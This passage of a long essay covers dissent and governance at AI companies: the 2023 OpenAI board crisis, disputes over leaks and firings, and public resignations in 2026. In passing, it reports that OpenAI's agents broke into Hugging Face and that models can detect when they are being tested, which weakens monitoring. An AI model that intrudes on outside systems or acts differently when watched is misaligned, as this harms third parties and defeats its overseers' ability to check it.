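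This motive is difficult to separate from loyalty. Many of the signatories had worked closely with Altman and Brockman, and they knew of no evidence that might have changed their minds. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without the two men there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). An employee who worried a great deal about AI safety could have signed for this reason alone, because if nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have gone on building similar systems without a nonprofit board above them.

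Toner acknowledged several of these motives on The TED AI Show. She said staff had heard that their only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. Some, she said, were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or did not want to lose their job. But she thought the press had paid too little attention to fear. In her account, employees who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return in case he came back anyway.

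Toner had an obvious interest in explaining away a letter that called for her resignation, and the letter can't show how many people signed out of fear. But the number of signatures supports part of her argument. Once almost everybody has signed, the few who haven't are easy to notice, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than the first few hundred.

In June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Bloomberg story. Even if she is right, the directors could still have had good reason to distrust Altman.

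### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee the promised review, and in December 2023 they hired WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, but not the full report.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between Altman and the former board. It found that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of AI development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also concluded that the board's original announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to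 OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale's findings were more favorable to the former directors than much of the coverage in November had been. The firm found that the directors had meant what they wrote and had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss a chief executive. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The summary doesn't say what Altman told the directors or whether it was true.

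Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, so they were reviewing a dispute whose outcome had given them their seats. That would have been a good reason to publish more of the report, though it doesn't mean WilmerHale got anything wrong. On the same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board, and elected three new directors. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

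### Toner and McCauley tell their side

In her first public account, in December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and declined to describe specific incidents. She also wrote on X that the directors had acted so that they could supervise the company and had not been "motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She said considerably more after WilmerHale finished its review.

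On May 26, 2024, former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley stood by Altman's dismissal in an article in The Economist. According to Business Insider, they wrote that senior leaders had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman and of behaviour that could be "characterized as psychological abuse". They argued that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was going badly, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, and that AI companies needed outside regulation.

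Two days later The TED AI Show released its interview with Toner. She said that the board had not known about the ChatGPT launch in advance and had received inaccurate information about safety processes. She also described a conflict of interest: Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but after years of such incidents all four directors had stopped believing what he told them. She added that the two executives who had complained about Altman in October had since tried to play down their complaints.

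Her last example was a paper for policymakers that she had co-written, published in autumn 2023. It appeared to criticise OpenAI and to treat its rival Anthropic more favourably, and it came out while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its products. Altman was unhappy about it, understandably, since few chief executives would welcome public criticism from one of their directors during a federal investigation.

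Toner said the paper's content had nothing to do with the dismissal. In her account, Altman responded to the paper by lying to other directors to get her off the board. This was in late October, when they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. Such lies would have been especially damaging to him because the directors could compare what he had told each of them. But her account also means that she was helping to decide the future of someone she believed was trying to remove her.

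In a statement read out at the end of the programme, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to WilmerHale's finding on safety and to the more than 95 percent of employees who had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That Thursday the new board answered the Economist article in the same magazine, according to *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024). The directors wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of almost daily contact. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needed effective regulation.

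Both boards could be right, because they were describing different periods. Altman had just been fired for a lack of candour and then reinstated, so he had good reason to be forthcoming with the new board. As reported, neither of the new board's replies addressed the startup fund or Toner's other examples. The staff letter doesn't address them either, since most of its signatories had never heard them.

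### Safety, honesty and control

People on both sides agreed that the directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular product or the speed of OpenAI's research. Toner's account is probably the strongest evidence of this. She works on AI policy and had faced months of criticism, so she could have presented the dismissal as a brave stand for safety, but she said it was about trust.

The directors needed to trust Altman partly so that they could oversee safety. They had no staff to check what he told them, and Toner described the chief executive as the board's main source of information about the company. If he misinformed them about the safety processes, they could not judge whether those processes worked, even if they had no objection to any model OpenAI had released. Harrison Dupré reported that Murati later gave sworn evidence of a similar problem. WilmerHale found that the decision to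 remove him did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security". That finding is compatible with this account, because directors can be satisfied with a product and still doubt the person who reports to them on its risks.

The dispute was also a struggle for control of OpenAI. The former directors believed that Altman had obstructed their oversight and tried to push out a critic. Many employees believed that four people who had given little evidence for their accusation were wrecking a company that others had built. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out when employees could leave, a partner was ready to hire them and investors wanted him back.

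On the evidence available by mid-2024, Altman's honesty seems to have been the main issue, and safety made it more serious than it would have been at an ordinary software company. But for most of the incidents, the public had only the former directors' word and had not seen the documents. Two of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman also changed course. Sutskever regretted taking part, and D'Angelo was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman in March 2024. Both may simply have decided that OpenAI was better off with Altman, whether or not he had been candid.

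## Leaks and dismissals for leaking

OpenAI's directors explained so little in November 2023 that outsiders depended heavily on leaks. Reporters obtained memos to staff, and people close to each side anonymously described private conversations. Leaks can reveal information that a company would never publish. But readers can rarely judge the source, and the company may fire an employee it identifies, rightly or wrongly, as the leaker.

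### How a leak becomes a story

Sources have different reasons to talk. A researcher may believe the company is hiding a danger, while an executive may want to damage a rival. A source with a bad motive can still give accurate information, as when a resentful employee hands over a genuine document, but the motive affects what the source leaves out.

Reporters prefer documents because they can check them, for example by comparing a memo with others from the same company or showing it to someone who should have received it. When leaked copies of OpenAI's exit agreements appeared in 2024, the company could hardly dispute terms it had written. But handing over a document can expose the source, because an employer can look up who opened a file or give each recipient a slightly different version. Many sources will therefore only describe what they have seen, and the reliability of their account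 depends on their memory and their position in the company. Reporters may use "a person familiar with the matter" both for someone who attended a meeting and for someone who heard about it secondhand.

A careful reporter looks for a second source who learned of the matter independently. Two employees who heard a rumour from the same colleague count as one source. A second source can be hard to find at an AI developer, because only a few people may know about a research project and all of them have promised to keep it confidential.

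Before publishing, the reporter normally puts the claims to the company and gives it a deadline to respond. The company can deny them, confirm them, add context or decline to comment. Declining tells readers very little, because a company that denied every false story would reveal the true ones by staying silent about them.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported on changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was based on that report, and TNW later added OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company's spokesperson said it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing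 teams were taking over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two accounts seem to agree on much of who handles which risks, and to differ mainly over whether the team still exists.

Anonymity protects the source, but it also hides most of what readers need to weigh the story. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* attributes its news with the phrase "Platformer has learned". Details such as the transfer of seven employees and a new title for the team's leader suggest a well-informed source, but readers can't tell whether this was one person or several, or whether they supported the change. Readers know more about the reporter's possible bias, because the column discloses that the reporter's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

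### The letter about Q*

On November 22, 2023, just after OpenAI's directors agreed to Altman's return, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had sent the board a letter before it dismissed him. According to two unnamed people, the letter warned that a discovery could threaten humanity and was one of several grievances that led to his removal. Reuters connected the letter with Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a project that some people at OpenAI thought might be a step towards artificial general intelligence. The model could reportedly solve maths problems at a schoolchild's level, which impressed researchers because language models were then bad at maths.

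Reuters said that it had not seen the letter, had received no reply from the staff who supposedly wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do. OpenAI declined to comment. One of the sources said that the company had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A spokesperson responded that the message, from Mira Murati, had only alerted employees to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. An employee could easily have taken such a message for confirmation.

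The Verge soon contradicted this account, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The earlier report relied on two unnamed people and The Verge's on one, and the public could not tell which of them had been in a position to know. A week later Altman declined to discuss Q* with The Verge but called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that at least the project was real.

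This partial truth made the rest of the story more believable, because somebody who knew about a secret project might well know about a secret letter too. But a person can know what a research team is working on without knowing what the directors have read. Helen Toner's denial in 2025 was about the letter, not the research.

Toner's denial is better evidence than the original report. She was one of the supposed recipients, she spoke under her own name, and she had little reason to hide the letter, since a warning from frightened researchers would have made the directors' decision look far more justified. She can vouch only for what reached her, and staff may have written something that never got to the whole board. But if the directors who dismissed Altman didn't know about a letter, it can't have been one of their reasons.

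People who repeated the story also tended to drop Reuters' caveats that it was relying on two sources and had not seen the letter. The claim that researchers had warned of a threat to humanity fit more easily in a headline without them. As a result, the story spread a false explanation of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. The Information broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, co-led by Ilya Sutskever, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

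Aschenbrenner told his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo the previous year arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to colleagues and some company leaders, then sent it to a couple of directors after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said that this angered the leadership and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

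The alleged leak involved a separate document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for comment about six months before his dismissal. He said he had first removed anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year goal.

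According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". In *OpenAI #8*, a post from June 2024, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that, if this was true, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower and its human resources department had admitted it. He added that it would also mean the department thought employees should keep important information from OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz had seen no denial at the time.

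The following month, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Directors are insiders, so sending them the memo wasn't a leak. It was closer to what a whistleblowing policy is supposed to encourage. Sending the planning document to outsiders could have broken a confidentiality rule even if the contents were harmless, and OpenAI was entitled to care about that.

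OpenAI may have dismissed Aschenbrenner for both reasons. The shared document would have given it grounds for discipline, and irritation over the memo could have turned a warning into a dismissal. The remark about the memo implies this, if he remembers it correctly, but the public has only his account of it. Mixed motives are hard to prove because the employer can point to a real breach. Many researchers who consult outside experts have probably shared something that a strict reader would call confidential, so a company that wants to dismiss one of them may easily find a reason.

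### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on.

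All three worked on safety, and two had jobs that involved outsiders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was the researchers' technical point of contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was involved in work across several companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, so people can follow what a model is doing and why. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

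The dismissed safety team members say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak describes a meeting in which the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. He was told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

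OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The disagreement is presumably over whether she used the access after making that request, and for what. The complaint she describes is about looking at information inside the company, not passing it to an outsider, so "leak" may not describe all three dismissals.

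#### The letter of October 8

A week after the first report, the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

They mainly argued that they had worked the way OpenAI expected its safety staff to. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to act in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI". They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied being the source for a September 1 article in The Information that reported concerns about whether people could monitor Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

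In much of the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, honour its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, and let its own researchers talk openly with external ones. On September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman had announced wider access for outside evaluators. The three feared that OpenAI would use their case to end METR's work or narrow what auditors could see.

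The fired researchers were blunter on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes Balesni as believing that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Wang warned remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

#### OpenAI's answer

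OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the researchers' conduct a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also gave NPR a memo that a research leader had sent to staff the day before the letter appeared. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, adding that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

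OpenAI gave individual news organisations only slightly more detail. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests contact with the evaluators was part of OpenAI's complaint but not all of it. METR declined to comment.

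An employer can have good reasons to say little in public about people it has dismissed, since details could invade their privacy or reveal the information the company wants to protect. Neither reason explains why OpenAI would not give the researchers themselves a written account. A more likely explanation is that a dismissed employee would want such an account as possible evidence in a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers might avoid writing one for that reason.

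#### Signal chats and a suspected leak of model designs

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (October 23, 2026) describes three safety researchers fired by OpenAI as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to leak model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny wrongdoing.

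Sharing a model's design would be more serious than telling an auditor slightly too much, because the design is among the most valuable things an AI developer owns and an auditor looking into a hacking incident would not necessarily need it. The use of Signal could also matter in itself, since an employer can't easily review messages on a private app or show afterwards that they were harmless. But people also use Signal for ordinary conversations, and many in AI safety have friends at other organisations, so the researchers' use of it is weak evidence about what they sent.

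OpenAI was also guarding against spying. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. That case involved a different person and a different kind of allegation, but it may have made managers quicker to see informal contact with outsiders as a threat.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired told the Wall Street Journal that the company had never informed them in writing of what they had supposedly leaked, according to *Três pesquisadores de segurança da OpenAI demitidos por vazamento contestam versão* (Rockweew, 2026), a Brazilian report from October 24. OpenAI has not published its investigation, so the public doesn't know exactly what information was involved, whether anyone outside the company misused it, which rule each researcher allegedly broke, or whether OpenAI had punished the same conduct before.

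The last of these may be the most useful to find out. If other staff regularly sent similar material to evaluators and kept their jobs, the researchers' claim of a pretext becomes much stronger. OpenAI's account becomes much stronger if it had clearly told the researchers to stop and they carried on. An independent reviewer, perhaps working for the Safety and Security Committee, could compare the cases without making any secrets public.

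The evidence doesn't yet establish either retaliation or a serious leak. The researchers have given specific accounts under their own names, which OpenAI could contradict if they were badly wrong. OpenAI has made only general accusations, but it has seen the messages and access records, which outsiders have not. The three may have broken a rule in good faith, because their jobs required them to share information and nobody had said precisely where to stop.

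### The case against leaking

The most obvious objection to leaking is security. An account of how a model gets past its safeguards can help someone misuse it, and a description of a company's defences can help a thief. The leaker may not be able to judge the risk, because a detail that seems harmless alone can be valuable to a competitor or an intelligence service that already has the rest. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed for leaking, had complained that the company guarded its secrets too loosely.

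Trade secrets matter for safety as well as for profit. If a researcher reveals a new training method because it seems dangerous, rival developers may copy it. The first company may then feel it has less time for testing. Competitors may need only to learn that the method works, because they then know where to look.

Leaks also make people less candid. A director who expects to read their own words in a newspaper will ask fewer awkward questions, and so will more junior staff. After a leak, companies tend to restrict who can see test results, and the people who lose access may include some who would have noticed a problem. Developers are also unlikely to open their records to outside evaluators they suspect of leaking.

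The harm from a leak varies greatly with what the source reveals. Disclosing that a company skipped a promised test, without describing how the model works, gives thieves and competitors almost nothing. Executives will still be more guarded afterwards, because the leak embarrasses them just as much.

Anonymous leaks also raise a problem of fairness, because an anonymous accuser risks less by exaggerating than a named one, and the person accused can't point out a grudge without knowing who is speaking. The Q* story shows that a leak can mislead even when the reporters are careful and the sources, as far as anyone knows, are sincere.

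### When the authorised channels fail

Companies usually answer that worried employees have better ways to raise concerns. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees called for stronger protection for people who speak out. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee until September 2024, so an employee with a complaint about him had reason to distrust it.

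The philosopher Richard De George argued in *Business Ethics* (1982) that an employee may go public if the company threatens serious harm to the public and the employee has told their superior and tried the other internal routes, as far as the board if necessary. In his view, going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will bring about change.

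De George's test is sensible for a car with a faulty fuel tank, but it is harder to apply to AI. Experts disagree about whether a given model threatens serious harm, and a company may release a model before a complaint has gone through internal channels. The test also depends on employees being able to go to the board safely. By Aschenbrenner's account, he took his concern to the directors without telling the press, and received a warning for it. If that is accurate, OpenAI taught its staff that going to the board could be about as risky as leaking, and a leaker has some chance of staying anonymous.

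Internal channels also can't inform anyone outside the company. A hotline report may lead the company to repeat a test, but customers and legislators will not learn that it nearly skipped it. Companies sometimes correct a practice only after it embarrasses them, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements. A leak seems easiest to defend in such a case, where the document is genuine, reveals little of technical value, and concerns something the company had little right to hide.

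Outside evaluators could make some leaks unnecessary. An organisation such as METR can read confidential records, agree to keep technical details private, and still tell the public whether it found a problem. But the developer's employees are the ones who know where the problems are, and they have to be willing to talk. METR and Redwood Research described their investigation of the Hugging Face attack as brief, so they probably depended a good deal on staff to show them what to read. Clear written rules about what staff may share with an evaluator, and over which app, would protect a company's secrets and make it harder to dismiss someone on a pretext. Without such rules, cautious employees will tell evaluators as little as possible.

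## Resignations with a public explanation

A researcher who resigns and publicly explains why gives up the job and the anonymity that a leaker usually keeps. But readers can then find out what the researcher did at the company and judge how much that person could have seen.

Most people who leave an AI developer give no public explanation. Some post a farewell that hints at unease without naming anything the company did. A few give reasons that other people can check or dispute, such as a product decision or a shortage of computing power for safety research. Such explanations are the most useful to regulators and reporters, though exit agreements can limit how specific a former employee is willing to be. Some of the most widely read resignations are hard to classify as either a vague farewell or a stated reason.

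### What quitting adds to a warning, and what it costs

An AI company employee's warning that the technology could be catastrophic is more persuasive if they give up their salary and shares to deliver it, because somebody who did not believe the warning would be less willing to lose the money. Economists call this a costly signal. It makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing, which sceptics often suspect because a product that could end the world must also be very powerful.

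The cost of resigning is evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. The cost also varies a great deal. A researcher who leaves just before their shares vest loses far more than one who has already sold millions of dollars' worth or has an offer from a rival.

People who resign also lose influence inside the company. They no longer see test results or attend launch meetings, and their successors may object less. Their knowledge goes out of date within a few months, as the company starts training models they have never seen. The company also loses its strongest critics, as Hirschman warned.

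### From Anthropic's founders to Zoë Hitzig

When Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, the two sides did not quarrel in public. OpenAI wished them well and said they were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded developer. Outsiders learned almost nothing from the 2020 announcement about the split that produced one of OpenAI's main rivals.

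Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, was much blunter when he resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left the same week with a friendly message. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Outsiders could compare the second complaint with OpenAI's public promise to give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. The new job reduced the personal consequences of speaking out, but it doesn't make his complaint about computing power any less accurate.

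People who resign publicly don't always accuse their employer of wrongdoing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and later put the odds of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to the commentator Andrew Doyle. Hinton said that he had left so he could speak freely and that Google had acted responsibly.

According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes when he resigned in February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. The letter was evidently heartfelt but fairly vague, because a reader could not tell from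 it what Anthropic should have done differently.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a New York Times opinion article. Her complaint was much narrower and concerned privacy and manipulation rather than extinction. OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it to an extent she considered unprecedented. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected these promises to erode because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". People can test this prediction by watching whether OpenAI changes those rules.

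Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced their departures in amicable posts in the same week. Half of the founding team had now left. Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew saw an ethical problem in the week's departures but acknowledged that turnover at large technology companies is normal.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to AI that is far more capable than people and helps build its own successors. He said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher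 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were locked in a race because they trusted no competitor to act responsibly. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces the post in which he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

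He was more cautious the next day in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He said the paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He also worried that models had become harder to monitor because they could now detect when people were testing them.

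The charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly therefore rests mostly on an argument about incentives, which an outsider could have made just as well. As an insider, Coxon could add what his colleagues said in private.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that the former Anthropic researcher had offered no screenshots, emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning, and nothing specific for regulators to act on. Forlini quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused the researcher of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said the researcher was not blowing the whistle because he had not revealed any non-public information about the companies' practices.

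By Near and Miceli's definition, Krietzberg seems mostly right. Coxon disclosed private conversations, at least in general terms, but he didn't identify a specific illegitimate practice that somebody could stop. The demand for documents doesn't quite fit his complaint, though, because a screenshot can't prove that a race between companies is a bad idea the way it can prove that a manager skipped a test. Forlini also conceded that Coxon's vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak without bearing the burden of proof.

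Resigning cost Coxon his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he had worked there for only four months, and that employees have to stay for six before their shares vest. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so even a small grant might have become valuable. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he may still be comfortably off, but his criticism of OpenAI went against his own financial interest.

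Four months is a short time to judge a company, but it also means he probably gave up little influence by leaving. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World argued that he could have done more good by raising his concerns internally, unless Anthropic had been ignoring him completely. That is a good argument for someone who approves releases, but a weaker one for a recently hired pretraining researcher who objected to the company's whole strategy.

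His first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. X counts repeat views by the same person, though some reports treated the number of views as the number of people.

The message was not new, so something else must explain most of the difference. Forlini pointed to anxiety after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and to growing public concern about data centres and jobs. Coxon had also spoken to the press beforehand. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, as paddo notes, which suggests an embargo. Embargoes are common for announcements and have no bearing on whether he was right.

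### What Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed

Senior staff have usually stayed quiet when a colleague resigned in protest. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

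Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. In the thread Nolan quotes, Marks said companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

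These replies corroborated Coxon's most surprising claim, that people inside the companies privately fear extinction, but supported his other claims less well. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger believed that Anthropic was doing its best. Coxon also wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's 10 percent covered the next ten years. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger said the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about AI systems that help to build increasingly capable successors.

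Hubinger's number was a personal estimate, and not an unusual one. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, found a typical estimate of 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. It was more unusual for the person in charge of the problem at a leading developer to volunteer such a figure publicly, weeks before a stock-market listing.

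In a calmer official response, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and supported a lawful, verifiable way for developers to pace the release of powerful models together. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. But according to Nolan, it told reporters on the day of Coxon's posts that it had begun training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. This made the accusation of racing easier to believe.

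### What followed, and how much of it Coxon caused

On September 12, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that spending even an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him saying "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow.

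Much of what the chief executives did was already under way before Coxon's posts. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own warning just before Coxon posted and said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down. Paddo describes the launch of Amodei's essay as coordinated, with four chief executives involved, which would be hard to arrange from nothing in four days. Coxon's posts probably affected the timing of the announcements and the size of their audience more than the executives' beliefs.

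Amodei also did not adopt Coxon's remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. Only a day after the essay came out, Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "changed nothing".

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Proposals included a special session, a select committee on AI, and a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same legislation. The order of events makes this hard to establish. The day after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, but he had already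 proposed barring superintelligent models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, but it may therefore have lost him the support of some legislators he needed.

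#### Testimony to the New York City Council

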